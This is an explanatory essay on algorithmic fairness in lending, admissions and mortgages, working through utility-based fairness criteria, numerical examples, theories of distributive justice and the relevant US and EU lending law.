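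They also respond to the objection that the example is unusual because the therapy would harm most people. They argue that a place at an overly demanding university may harm a student, and that parole may harm a prisoner who reoffends and returns to prison with a longer criminal record. These comparisons support the point that favourable decisions can do harm, but they do not show how often this happens or that the harm outweighs the value of having had the chance.

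### Equal admission and unequal benefit

In *When fairness metrics fail*, Fadina and Schmidt (2024) apply the same approach to college admission. They compare a standard group with a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and measure the protected group's disadvantage as the difference between the two groups' average utilities. A college admits 80% of the applicants from each group, so it satisfies statistical parity. Among the admitted students, 90% of the standard group and 70% of the protected group graduate. A degree is worth 170,000, an illustrative sum they base on an earlier study. Dropping out and not being admitted are both worth 0.

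In the standard group, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of applicants get a degree, compared with 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% in the protected group. The difference of 16 percentage points is worth 0.16 × 170,000 = 27,200 per applicant.

Admitting more people from the protected group does not close the gap. If the college admitted all of them and 70% still graduated, the protected group would remain behind by 0.02 × 170,000 = 3,400. To reach equality, it would have to admit about 103% of them. Fadina and Schmidt conclude that the college must also help more of these students to graduate.

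If the number of places is fixed, however, each additional place for one group comes from the other, so the gap narrows partly because the standard group is worse off. With 1,000 places for 1,000 standard and 250 protected applicants, the groups become equal when the college admits about 97% of the protected group and 76% of the standard group.

Fadina and Schmidt next suppose that students who drop out have debts of 60,000. With equal admission rates, the gap grows to 36,800. If the college admits everyone in the protected group, the group averages 0.7 × 170,000 − 0.3 × 60,000 = 101,000, while the standard group averages 117,600. The remaining gap of 16,600 is almost five times as large as without debt. Without debt, admission could not hurt anyone, because dropping out was no worse than not enrolling. With debt, admission leaves students worse off on average if their chance of graduating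 is below 60,000 / 230,000 = 0.26.

Statistical parity misses this gap. Predictive parity would have detected a problem, because 90% of admitted students graduate in one group and 70% in the other, but it would not have measured how much the difference matters.

### How large a gap can nearly equal rates hide?

In practice, rates are never exactly equal, and a regulator might accept a small difference. Fadina and Schmidt examine this kind of tolerance, known as ε-fairness, in which the probabilities for two groups may differ by up to a small number ε. They first show that the difference in average utility between two groups is always the sum of three products:

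utility gap = (w11 − w10) × difference in the share approved who would repay

+ (w00 − w01) × difference in the share refused who would default

+ (w10 − w01) × difference in the share approved

Each share is a fraction of all applicants in the group. In the lending example, with Baumann's weights, the gap is 15 × 0.31 + 1 × (−0.29) − 4 × 0.30 = 3.16. This equals the difference between the averages, which are 5.78 for the better-off group and 2.62 for the poorer one.

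Fadina and Schmidt then prove that if either of the first two shares differs at all between the groups, the gap can be arbitrarily large, depending on the weights. Suppose the share of applicants who receive and repay a loan differs by 0.1 percentage points, and only a repaid loan has any value. If that value is 1,000,000, the gap is 1,000, and if it is 1,000,000,000, the gap is 1,000,000. Fadina and Schmidt therefore say that an ε-fair system can be "maximally unfair".

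The phrase overstates the result. Choosing a unit of utility a thousand times smaller makes the gap a thousand times larger without changing anything in people's lives. The theorem becomes informative only when the unit is fixed, for example as a sum of money. Even then, the gap in this example is always a thousandth of what is at stake for each person. That can still be too much if a thousandth of a group loses their homes, but it is serious because losing a home is serious, and the small difference in rates doesn't hide how much each person stands to lose.

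Fadina and Schmidt note that utilities usually have natural limits, and their second result uses this. Let K be the largest of the three differences between weights in the equation above, ignoring signs, and let ε be the largest of the three differences between shares. Each product is then at most ε × K, so the whole gap cannot exceed 3εK.

With Baumann's weights, K is 15. If a regulator kept the differences in all three shares to at most one percentage point, the utility gap would be at most 3 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.45. The true gap can't exceed this limit, but it is often much smaller. In the lending example, where ε is 0.31, the limit is 13.95 and the true gap is 3.16. For the college with student debt, the limit is 110,400, three times the true gap, because two of the three products are zero.

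The limit applies only if all three shares are close. Statistical parity controls only the last one, which is why the college could admit both groups at the same rate and still have such a large gap. Two combinations of standard criteria make all the shares equal, and so guarantee equal average utility for any weights the groups have in common: equalized odds with equal base rates, and sufficiency with statistical parity. But the second can also hold only if base rates are equal, so neither is possible when 80% of one group would repay and 50% of the other.

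The problem is easier if a refusal is worth the same to everyone, whether or not they would have repaid. Whether refused applicants would have repaid then no longer affects the gap, and statistical parity together with predictive parity is enough. Fadina and Schmidt recommend this simplified version because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Because all of these shares are estimates, Fadina and Schmidt calculate a worst case by combining the highest plausible share for the standard group with the lowest plausible share for the protected group. If the college's estimates of its graduates' shares could be off by up to 2 percentage points for the standard group and 5 for the smaller protected group, the gap of 27,200 could be as large as 0.23 × 170,000 = 39,100. The worst-case gap is larger for small groups because their shares are harder to estimate.

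### A mortgage example that goes wrong

In Fadina and Schmidt's other example, people want to buy a house for 300,000, have 90,000 in savings and need to borrow the rest. After ten years, the result is worth 310,000 to those who repay and 160,000 to those who default and have to sell the house cheaply. People who do not get a mortgage and rent instead end up with 190,000, so borrowers who default are worse off than people who were refused a loan.

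The bank approves 80% of the applicants in each group. Of these borrowers, 95% repay in the standard group and 90% in the protected group. The average utilities are 280,000 and 274,000, a gap of 6,000.

Fadina and Schmidt then look for an approval rate that would close the gap and conclude that the bank should approve fewer people from the protected group, 60% instead of 80%. They reason that default is so harmful that the group is better off with fewer mortgages. But when they lower the approval rate to 60%, they mistakenly keep the share of applicants who receive a mortgage and repay it at 72%. This is impossible, because the share who repay a mortgage cannot exceed the share who receive one.

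If 90% of borrowers repay at any approval rate, an approval is worth 0.9 × 310,000 + 0.1 × 160,000 = 295,000 on average. This is 105,000 more than a refusal. With approval rate q, the protected group's average is:

190,000 + 105,000 × q

Setting this equal to 280,000 gives q = 90/105, or about 0.86, so the bank must approve more people from the protected group. Lowering the approval rate to 60% would reduce the group's average to 253,000 and increase the gap from 6,000 to 27,000.

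The break-even probability of repayment is (190,000 − 160,000) / (310,000 − 190,000 − 160,000 + 190,000) = 30,000 / 150,000 = 0.2. A default is worse than a refusal, but a repaid mortgage is so much better than either that a 20% chance of repaying is enough to offset the risk of default. Turning applicants away would help the group only if their chance of repaying were below 20%.

The 86% figure assumes that the additional borrowers are as reliable as the existing ones. They are probably less reliable, because the bank will have approved the safest applicants first. If only 60% of the additional borrowers repay, each gains 60,000 on average, and the approval rate has to rise to 90%. If fewer than 40% repay, the gap remains even when the bank approves everyone.

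The example also treats the 90,000 in savings inconsistently. Fadina and Schmidt subtract it from the results for people with a mortgage but add it to the result for people without one. Subtracting it consistently, or leaving it out of the comparison, lowers the value of a refusal by 90,000 relative to a mortgage. On the scale they use for borrowers, a refusal falls from 190,000 to 100,000, which is below the 160,000 for a default. No applicant would then have a financial reason to avoid a mortgage, and equal utility would require an approval rate of about 83%. Both corrections lead to more approvals.

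Fadina and Schmidt's other recommendation, to reduce the damage that a default does, still holds after these corrections. In their original figures, the gap arises because 8% of the protected group's applicants default, compared with 4% in the standard group, and each default is worth 150,000 less than a repaid mortgage. If better terms for distressed borrowers halved that difference, the gap would shrink from 6,000 to 3,000 without any change in who gets a mortgage.

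### May a bank refuse a loan for the applicant's own good?

An applicant whose p is below the break-even probability has still chosen to ask for the loan. Refusing it for the applicant's own good is paternalistic because it overrides their choice in order to protect them. A bank, a regulator or the designer of a utility function may have no right to do this.

Applicants can turn down a loan they have been approved for. Those who knew their chances of repaying and what a default would mean for them would decline a loan that was not worth the risk, so offering it would do them no harm. Similarly, a hospital could offer the cancer drug to more minority patients, explain the risk of side effects and let them choose. The claim that equal approval rates can hurt people therefore assumes that some of them accept offers they would refuse if better informed, or that they have no real choice. The congenital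 disorder is different because the person the therapy affects cannot yet make decisions.

Applicants have reasons to distrust a bank's judgement of their interests. They may know things about themselves that the data leave out, and they know what the money is for. A loan to repair the car that someone needs to get to work may be worth far more than the +10 in Baumann's matrix. A bank can also use the applicant's own good as an excuse to refuse customers it does not want.

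But a bank has seen how thousands of similar loans ended, while an applicant may have borrowed only once or twice. The bank also sets the interest rate and terms, which help determine how likely a default is and how much damage it does. A rule against lending to people who cannot repay therefore keeps the lender from profiting at the borrower's expense, which makes the rule harder to dismiss as paternalism. This defence is strongest when the borrower's break-even probability is above the bank's threshold, because only then does the bank have a reason to offer loans that are bad for borrowers. No such loans exist under Baumann's original weights, because the bank protects its profits by rejecting everyone whose probability of repaying is below 0.6, and the borrower's break-even probability is only 0.31.

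Counting defaults as harms doesn't require anyone to refuse loans, either. If an auditor uses the utility matrix and finds that a bank's lending leaves a group worse off, the auditor can recommend smaller loans, lower interest or gentler treatment of defaulters. Each of these raises p or makes a default less harmful, and applicants still decide for themselves whether to borrow.

The law already limits this freedom for mortgages. In the United States, lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith effort to establish that the borrower can repay. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *executive order seeks to promote mortgage lending by community and smaller banks* (2026), a lender can meet this duty by issuing a "qualified mortgage". Depending on the loan, the lender then has either a safe harbour or a presumption of compliance that the borrower can challenge. The European Union's 2014 Mortgage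 Credit Directive allows a lender to grant a mortgage only if an assessment shows that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations. A 2023 directive sets a similar condition for consumer loans.

The American rule is under political pressure. In March 2026, an executive order directed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the rule, to consider easing it for smaller banks. According to the order, as quoted in the ABA Banking Journal, regulation has led to "reduced access to credit for some creditworthy borrowers", including rural households and those with low and moderate incomes. Financial Services Perspectives (2026) noted that the existing rules remained fully in effect. In July the bureau requested public comment on possible changes, according to Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights*.

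The order's complaint concerns w01, the harm of refusing people who would have repaid, while the rule exists mainly because of w10, the harm of a default. With Baumann's weights, refusing an applicant who has a 70% chance of repaying leaves them 6.2 worse off in expectation than approving them. If the harm of a default is 50 instead of 5, approval leaves the same applicant 7.3 worse off than refusal. A stricter rule can protect such applicants or shut them out, depending on how much a default harms them, so counting refusals isn't enough to tell which.

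The order proposes a broader safe harbour for mortgages that a bank keeps instead of selling to investors. A bank that keeps a loan bears the loss if the borrower defaults, so it has its own reason to be careful. But Fadina and Schmidt observe that a mortgage default can be a small risk for the bank and a large one for the borrower. Suppose the buyer in their example defaults early, while still owing 210,000, and the house sells for that amount. The bank gets all its money back, but the buyer loses the house and the 90,000 in savings.

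## Why can the same decision matter more to a poorer person?

If the buyer in the mortgage example has nothing besides that 90,000 in savings, an early default leaves them with no home and no money for emergencies. A buyer with another million in the bank would soon recover. Both have D = 1 and Y = 0, so a matrix of four fixed weights gives them the same w10. For the two buyers to get different weights, the weights must depend on people's circumstances as well as on D and Y. In a footnote to the lending matrix, Baumann suggests adding factors such as wealth, because members of a marginalised group might gain more from a loan.

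### The utility space

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) describes how such differences arise. It extends a framework by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, who also devised the example of the congenital disorder. Their framework has four stages, or "spaces", that run from a person's innate potential to the decision. The paper adds a fifth, the utility space.

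| Space | What it contains | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | What a person could have become | The potential to become a reliable borrower |
| Construct | What the person is really like | The actual ability to repay |
| Observed | Measurements of the person | Recorded income and past payments |
| Decision | What the system does | Approval or refusal |
| Utility | What the decision is worth to the person | How much better or worse off the loan leaves them |

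Inequality between groups can enter at each step. Women may be more likely than men to be single parents with unpredictable expenses, which makes it harder for them to repay (life's bias). Clerks may give men more time to pay, so women's records show more late payments (measurement bias). A model may approve men and women at different rates even though their records are equally good (technical bias).

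In the last step, utility can differ from the decision for two reasons. One is the person's real characteristics, such as the ability to repay. The utility matrix represents these through Y, but Weerts and colleagues link utility to the construct space, meaning the person's true ability rather than the record of it. If a clerk marks a woman's payment as late after three days but gives a man two weeks, she may have a failure on her record that did her very little harm. A matrix based on the record would overstate the harm of the loan itself, although the bad record may harm her later.

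The other reason is that people's circumstances are unequal. A job interview is worth more to an unemployed applicant than to one who already has a job. If unemployment is more common in one group, equal interview rates bring that group a larger average benefit. A loan may likewise be worth more to a group with less money. When a medical test wrongly predicts that patients will develop a deadly disease, they receive a preventive treatment with severe side effects, which does more damage to those already in poor health.

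Unemployment makes a favourable decision more valuable, and poor health makes a mistaken one more harmful. Having little money can do both, because a poor borrower has more use for a loan and less to fall back on after a default. In their lending case, Weerts and colleagues mention only that a loan benefits a poorer borrower more.

They also distinguish between unequal utility caused by bad luck and unequal utility caused by choice. A refusal is worse for someone whom other lenders also turn away because of unconscious bias. That person is not responsible for the difference, whereas a borrower who deliberately withholds payments is responsible for theirs. Luck egalitarianism holds that only unchosen inequalities are unjust, so on this view a fair system would correct for the first difference but not the second.

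### What people can do with a resource

Baumann and colleagues trace the case for unequal weights to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. In the lectures *The Standard of Living* (1985), Sen compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more, but has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is more undernourished. Sen concludes that the richer person does not have the higher standard of living. People's lives depend on what they can do and be, which Sen calls their capabilities. Two people can convert the same resource into very different capabilities.

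*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to people who can and can't repay a loan. The idea also applies to other differences, such as disability. A loan of 10,000 may buy one person a car to get to work, but a wheelchair user who has to spend 4,000 of it on adaptations can afford only a cheaper and less reliable car.

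In this case, the disadvantaged person gets less from the loan, so a resource need not do more good to people who have less. Sen's argument shows only that the benefit varies, and that one has to look at people's lives to find out how.

Sen also questioned whether utility is the right thing to measure. In an earlier lecture, *Equality of What?*, he imagined a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any income as someone who is very easily pleased. A rule that maximises total utility would give the disabled person less money. Equalising utility would give them more, but only as long as they are unhappy. If they are cheerful and have modest hopes, they may have as much utility as anyone else and so no claim to help, even though they still cannot move about freely.

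Hertweck and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining utility as what people have objective reasons to desire, whether or not it makes them happy. By this definition, being able to get to work is a benefit even for someone who has given up hoping for it. Experts and the people affected still have to decide what counts as a benefit and how to measure it.

### The same sum at two incomes

Low income has a more predictable effect than disability, because most economists assume that money has diminishing marginal utility, meaning that the more people have, the less an additional unit adds to their well-being. A simple model sets utility equal to the natural logarithm of income, written ln, so that equal percentage changes in income have equal effects. An extra 2,000 raises an income of 20,000 by 10% but an income of 60,000 by only 3.3%.

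Suppose a repaid loan leaves a borrower 2,000 better off, for example because it paid for a training course. A default leaves the borrower 4,000 worse off, and a refusal changes nothing. The utilities below are changes from the person's starting point.

| | Income of 20,000 | Income of 60,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid loan | ln(22,000/20,000) = 0.095 | ln(62,000/60,000) = 0.033 | 2.9 |
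| Default | ln(16,000/20,000) = −0.223 | ln(56,000/60,000) = −0.069 | 3.2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | |
| Break-even probability | 0.70 | 0.68 | |

For very small sums, both ratios would be 3, because one income is three times the other. But a gain of 2,000 makes the poorer borrower noticeably richer, so each further unit gained adds less utility than the one before. A loss makes them noticeably poorer, so each further unit lost hurts more.

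The poorer borrower has almost three times as much to gain and more than three times as much to lose. Because the loss grows slightly more than the gain, the poorer borrower needs a slightly higher chance of repaying to benefit from the loan. If utility were simply money, both borrowers would break even at a repayment chance of 4,000/6,000 = 0.67.

Low income therefore raises the stakes but does not by itself favour approval. If both borrowers have a 90% chance of repaying, the poorer one can expect to gain 0.063 from the loan and the richer one 0.023. At 69%, the poorer one can expect a tiny loss and the richer one a tiny gain. At 60%, the bank's threshold in the earlier example, both can expect to lose, but the poorer borrower's expected loss is four times as large (0.032 against 0.008).

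These results bear on a proposal in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021). Using mortgages as an example, the paper notes that a loan may benefit a poorer applicant more, and that a lender could prefer disadvantaged applicants even if they are somewhat more likely to default. This preference makes sense when funds are limited and the loans are safe. A poorer applicant with an 85% chance of repaying can expect to gain 0.048, about twice as much as a richer one with a 90% chance. If the poorer applicant's chance is below 70%, however, their greater need for money is a reason not to lend to them. Giving extra priority to the worse off would not turn an applicant's expected loss into a gain.

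*Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* also treats the decision as an amount, from zero to the sum the applicant requested. A smaller loan reduces the added risk of having a low income. If the bank halves the loan, so that the poorer borrower stands to gain 1,000 or lose 2,000, their break-even probability falls from 0.70 to 0.68. If it lends a third of the original amount, the poorer borrower's stakes are the same share of income as the richer borrower's, and both have the same break-even probability.

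The logarithm is a convenient assumption about how people value income. If utility is −1/income instead, the benefit of extra income shrinks faster as people get richer. The poorer borrower's gain is then 8.5 times the richer one's, and their loss is 10.5 times as large. The break-even probability of repayment is 0.73 for the poorer borrower and 0.69 for the richer one. Under both formulas, the poorer borrower has more at stake and needs a better chance of repaying, but the size of the difference in stakes depends heavily on the formula.

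### Equal utility requires unequal approval rates

Suppose everyone in a better-off group earns 60,000 and everyone in a poorer group earns 20,000. A bank approves 60% of the better-off applicants, and 90% of approved applicants in each group repay. With logarithmic utility, the average gain per approved applicant is 0.023 in the better-off group and 0.063 in the poorer group. The better-off group therefore gains 0.6 × 0.023 = 0.014 per applicant. For the poorer group to gain the same amount, the bank would have to approve 0.014/0.063, or about 21%, of its applicants.

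Few people who worry about poor borrowers would want a group to get fewer loans because each loan helps that group more. The calculation follows Hertweck and colleagues, who count only what people gain or lose from the decision, not how well off they are overall.

Counting people's overall level of utility would reverse the conclusion, but then no approval rate would be high enough to make the groups equal. Their starting levels differ by ln(60,000/20,000) = 1.10. Approving everyone in the poorer group and nobody in the other would shrink this gap by only 0.063, or about 6%. It would be unreasonable to expect a bank to remove an inequality this large by choosing whom to lend to.

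The result also depends on the assumption that a refusal costs nothing. Gupta and colleagues argue that turning away a qualified applicant can cost much more in disadvantaged groups, whose members have fewer alternatives. Suppose that poorer applicants whom the bank refuses have to use an expensive lender and end up 2,000 worse off, while better-off applicants find another bank at no cost. A refusal is then worth ln(18,000/20,000) = −0.105 to a poorer applicant. With approval rate q, the poorer group's average is:

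−0.105 + (0.063 + 0.105) × q

This equals 0.014 when q is about 0.70, so the bank should now approve 70% of the poorer group instead of 21%.

The poorer applicants' break-even probability also falls, from 0.70 to 0.37. In this example, a lack of alternatives is a much stronger reason to approve poor applicants than low income is. Low income and a lack of alternatives often go together, which may be why it seems obvious that a poorer person has more to gain from an approval. An auditor who knows only applicants' incomes cannot tell whether equal utility requires 21% or 70%.

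Weerts and colleagues conclude more generally that correcting for unjust differences in utility requires treating groups differently, even if no bias affects the earlier steps. The fair rates then depend on the utility function, and neither statistical parity nor equalized odds is the right measure in general.

### One set of weights per group, or per person?

The simplest way to account for people's circumstances is to give each group its own utility matrix. Gupta and colleagues test this on the German credit dataset by assuming that women gain more than men from a loan they repay. They compare rules that use one threshold for everyone with rules that use separate thresholds for men and women. Each rule produces some profit for the bank and some degree of fairness. The researchers measure how much of the range between the worst and the ideal combination of the two each kind of rule can cover.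 Rules with a single threshold cover 47% of that range, while rules with separate thresholds cover 92%.

Separate thresholds still have an advantage when men and women have the same weights. If the aim is to make their utilities equal, separate thresholds cover 82% and a single threshold covers 18%. Weights are also distinct from thresholds, so an auditor can use separate weights to evaluate a bank that applies one threshold to everybody.

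Using a single weight for each group works badly when people within a group differ. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in the poorer group earn 20,000 and the other 20 earn 60,000. If everyone has a 90% chance of repaying, a loan is worth 0.8 × 0.063 + 0.2 × 0.023 = 0.055 on average in this group. If the bank approves only the 20 applicants who earn 60,000, an audit that uses this average as the group's weight gives a benefit of 20 × 0.055 / 100 = 0.011 per applicant. The true figure is 20 × 0.023 / 100 = 0.005. The audit's figure is too high because the average includes the higher value of a loan to the 80 poorer applicants, none of whom received one.

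Giving each person a separate weight would capture how much more the same decision can matter to someone poorer. Baumann and colleagues also consider a middle course, using narrower and narrower groups, but warn that moral judgements become harder as the number of groups grows. Someone would have to decide what a default means for a divorced woman over 50 in a rural area, and for thousands of other combinations of traits.

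A formula such as the logarithm avoids that difficulty because one curve covers all incomes, and the bank already knows what applicants earn. But a retired person with a small pension and large savings looks poor on this scale, and the formula leaves out health, dependants and whether relatives could help in an emergency. Asking about all of these would make the weights more accurate, but it would intrude on applicants' privacy and give them a reason to describe their situation in whatever way is most likely to get them a loan.

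An auditor can still learn something from group membership that income does not show. If other lenders discriminate against an ethnic minority, a refusal is worse for its members than for equally rich people outside it. Hertweck and colleagues recommend comparing groups only when membership plausibly causes inequality, directly or indirectly. That condition would support a separate weight for refusals in this case, but not for two groups that differ only by chance.

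### Does this stereotype people?

Weighting by group membership treats a wealthy woman as if she needed a loan badly, and a poor man as if he didn't, based on averages for women and men. This looks like the kind of generalisation that fairness criteria are supposed to prevent.

One reply is that the prediction already generalises, because p comes from other people's records. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck, Heitz and colleagues (2022) accept that using such group-based probabilities inevitably violates people's right to be treated as individuals. They suggest that group fairness can guarantee that the resulting benefits and harms are spread proportionally across groups.

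This is a good reason to compare groups, since a system that wrongs everyone a little should at least not place most of the burden on one group. It is a weaker reason to use group weights in individual cases, because that adds a second generalisation to the first. If the bank can find out that an applicant is rich, it has no good reason to assume otherwise.

Giving each person their own weight does not remove every complaint, however. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), Binns imagines a bank that wants to account for the structural disadvantages women face. It can use a group measure, or an individual measure that adjusts women's features before comparing them with men's. Either way, a man may object that he has lost a loan to a "less qualified" woman. Contrary to a common assumption, Binns argues, individual measures prevent such complaints only if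 they ignore structural disadvantage, and some group measures ignore it too. The disagreement is about whether the bank should correct for the disadvantage at all.

Weerts and colleagues report the common criticism that separate thresholds hold each group to a different standard, so that an approval means something different for men and for women. But they point out that a single threshold can also create different standards. If biased records lower every woman's score by about the same amount, a woman has to be more reliable than a man to reach the same score. A lower threshold for women then restores a common standard.

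That defence works for measurement bias, where the scores are wrong, but not for unequal utility, where the scores may be right but a loan affects the groups differently. In that case the bank really would be applying different standards of reliability, and it would need Long's argument that the harms of error differ. The applicant's own income and alternatives support that argument far better than their sex or ethnicity does.

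### What the law allows a lender to use

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. A bank that set a separate approval threshold for women because a loan is worth more to them would be treating applicants differently by sex. The Act permits special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged people under certain conditions, but since 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to stop for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies.

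The Act also prohibits discrimination against applicants because some or all of their income comes from public assistance. A lender may ask about such income to judge how large it is and how long it will probably last, but may not reject applicants simply because they receive benefits, even if it believes that a default would hurt them more. Low income itself is not a prohibited ground. A lender can therefore consider that an applicant's income is 20,000, but must treat 20,000 in benefits like 20,000 in wages if both are equally secure.

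European Union directives prohibit discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, including loans. They allow member states to compensate for disadvantages linked to these traits. The 2023 directive on consumer credit requires lenders to assess applicants' income, expenses and other financial circumstances, but bars them from using sensitive data such as ethnic origin and health. A lender is therefore not allowed to ask whether poor health would make a default harder to bear. None of these directives lists receiving public assistance as a separate ground of discrimination.

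These rules make weights based on finances much easier to use in a lending decision than weights based on group membership. They leave more room for an audit, which can compare groups without changing any applicant's threshold. US mortgage lenders must collect data on applicants' race and sex, but lenders generally may not ask for it on most other consumer loans, so an auditor of those loans has to estimate who belongs to which group.

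## Should disadvantage count as utility, as a moral claim or as priority?

Suppose a bank can make one more loan and has two applicants, each with a 90% chance of repaying. One earns 20,000 a year and the other 60,000. People who would choose the poorer applicant may disagree about why. Some think the loan will do that applicant more good. Others think someone in greater need is entitled to it. Still others think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, even if the benefit is no larger.

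These reasons put low income in different parts of a fairness formula:

| Low income counts as | Where it enters | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The weights w11, w10, w01 and w00 | The decision changes a poorer person's life more |
| A moral claim | The feature J | Being poor affects what a person is entitled to |
| Priority | A welfare weight, which multiplies the person's utility | The same change matters more when it happens to a poorer person |

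Suppose the poorer applicant has a disability and must spend part of the loan on adaptations, so that the loan would do both applicants the same amount of good. Anyone who preferred the poorer applicant only because the loan would do that applicant more good now has no preference, but someone who gives priority to the worse off still prefers the poorer applicant.

### A larger benefit

Counting low income as utility requires only the factual assumption that money has diminishing marginal utility, not special concern for the poor. In the earlier example, the poorer applicant had almost three times as much to gain from the loan, so someone who cares equally about everyone can prefer that applicant.

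The pattern of justice determines how a larger benefit to poorer applicants affects lending. A bank that maximises total utility lends to the poorer applicant, but one that equalises the average gains of two groups approves fewer poorer applicants, as in the earlier example with the 21% approval rate.

*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) maximises total welfare but acknowledges that this objective ignores how welfare is distributed. If half of a population has a welfare of 1 and the other half 0, the total is the same as if everyone had 0.5. Maximising the total also favours whoever gains most, who may not be the person who is worse off, as Sen's example of the disabled person showed. Anyone who would favour the worse-off person in that case needs a reason other than the size of the benefit.

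### A claim to the benefit

Baumann and colleagues call the feature J a claim differentiator, because it separates people with different moral claims to utility. Hertweck and colleagues mention need, contribution and responsibility as possible grounds for a claim. They expect the right choice to vary with context and people to disagree about it. They also acknowledge that the claim differentiator is their own concept, not an established one in political philosophy.

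If moral claims rest on need, low income is an obvious candidate for J, but the formula then doesn't require decisions to favor poor people. Suppose a bank compares men and women and sets J to income. It approves 90% of high-income applicants and 10% of low-income applicants, with the same rates for men and women. If a loan is worth the same to everyone with the same income, the bank passes, because the formula requires equality only between people with the same J. It doesn't specify how much more a person with a stronger claim should receive. The bank would still pass if the comparison were restricted to low-income applicants, since 10% of the men and 10% of the women among them get loans. Requiring more loans for people in need would take an additional rule that ranks claims, which is close to giving those people priority.

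Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, start from the opposite question of what should not affect a person's prospects. They divide people's features into circumstances, such as race or the social class of one's parents, and features for which people are accountable. Following economists, they call the second kind "effort", although it can include talent. They leave society to decide which features belong in each group.

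Effort-based utility, d, is what a person should receive on the basis of effort alone. Actual utility, a, is what the person gets from the decision. The difference is the person's advantage:

u = a − d

An employee who receives a salary of 45,000 but whose education and experience merit 50,000 has an advantage of −5,000. Equality of opportunity requires that, among people with the same d, the distribution of advantage, u, does not depend on circumstances. If low income is a circumstance, it must not worsen the prospects of an equally deserving applicant. This protects poorer people from being penalised, but it does not entitle them to more than a richer person with the same d.

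Heidari and colleagues derive several standard criteria from this rule. When utility is the decision D, the rule gives statistical parity if everyone has the same d, and equalized odds if d is the outcome Y. These assumptions match the ones that Baumann and colleagues attach to the same criteria. Subtracting d makes no difference here, because the comparison already holds d fixed.

According to Heidari and colleagues, someone who justifies equalized odds in this way assumes that everyone with the same Y is equally deserving. They object that Y may reflect past injustice. In lending, a car repair can push a poor borrower into default when a richer one would pay for it from savings. If only the ability to repay gives someone a claim to a loan, people who can't repay because they are poor have no claim.

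One response is to judge people relative to others in the same circumstances. The economist John Roemer proposed measuring effort by a person's rank within their own group. Heidari and colleagues give the example of four job applicants, treating years of education as effort and gender as circumstance:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| More education | Alice, 5 years | Ben, 7 years |
| Less education | Anna, 3 years | Bob, 5 years |

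If absolute effort counts, as in the version they attribute to the philosopher John Rawls, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because both have five years of education. If rank counts, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben and may get a better job than Bob.

A bank that followed Roemer would rank applicants by reliability within each income class and treat applicants with the same rank alike. It would therefore approve the same share of every class, which is statistical parity. This removes the penalty for being poor, but it may lead the bank to lend to people whose probability of repaying is below their break-even probability.

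Heidari and colleagues also defend the assumption behind predictive parity, that a prediction can create a claim. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they create, whether or not they cause an accident, because luck largely determines who does. The comparison with lending is weak, since drivers choose to drink, while a low predicted chance of repaying may simply reflect a low income. Their other example is closer to a case of responsibility, because the prediction is based on how people have studied. Students on an online course are told whether they are predicted to pass an exam, and those who fail must wait a year to retake it. Students who are told they will pass should then be equally likely to do so, whichever group they belong to.

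If fairness criteria express different views about what people deserve, the proofs that they conflict are less troubling. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these views is acceptable in a given context, so there is no need to satisfy both. This argument resolves the conflict only for people who agree on what borrowers are accountable for.

### Priority and the patterns of justice

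A pattern of justice determines how utility should be distributed among people with equal claims. Their shares do not have to be equal. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of combining desert with a rule that maximizes the utility of the worst-off group among equally deserving people.

Baumann and colleagues define four patterns for two groups. In the formulas below, each average covers only the people whose claims count.

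Equality: E(U ∣ A = 0) = E(U ∣ A = 1)

Maximin: choose the decision rule that makes the lower of the two averages as high as possible

Prioritarianism: choose the decision rule that maximises k × E(U) of the worse-off group + E(U) of the better-off group, where k is greater than 1

Sufficientarianism: E(U ∣ A = a) ≥ t for every group a, where t is a minimum level

Suppose a bank can choose among four decision rules, which produce these average utilities:

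| | Better-off group | Poorer group | Sum | Pattern that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 9 | 1.5 | 10.5 | Largest total |
| Rule 2 | 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 | Prioritarianism with k = 2 |
| Rule 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | Maximin |
| Rule 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | Equality |

Sufficientarianism with t = 2 accepts every rule except rule 1. Prioritarianism selects rule 1 if k is below 1.67, rule 2 if k is between 1.67 and 5, and rule 3 if k is above 5. Maximin is therefore the extreme case, in which the worse-off group gets all the weight. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) likewise treats maximin and the plain total as special cases of a single weighted sum.

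An auditor can check equality and sufficientarianism by looking at what the bank did. According to *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, maximin and prioritarianism also require a comparison with what else was possible. An auditor who saw only the averages of 4 and 3.5 could not tell whether the bank had done its best for the poorer group.

A utilitarian can object to any k above 1. Moving from rule 1 to rule 2 lowers the better-off group's utility by 2.5 and raises the poorer group's by 1.5. If these utilities measure welfare correctly, the change reduces total welfare. A prioritarian accepts this loss because the gain goes to people who have less. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that giving everyone the same weight is also a value judgement.

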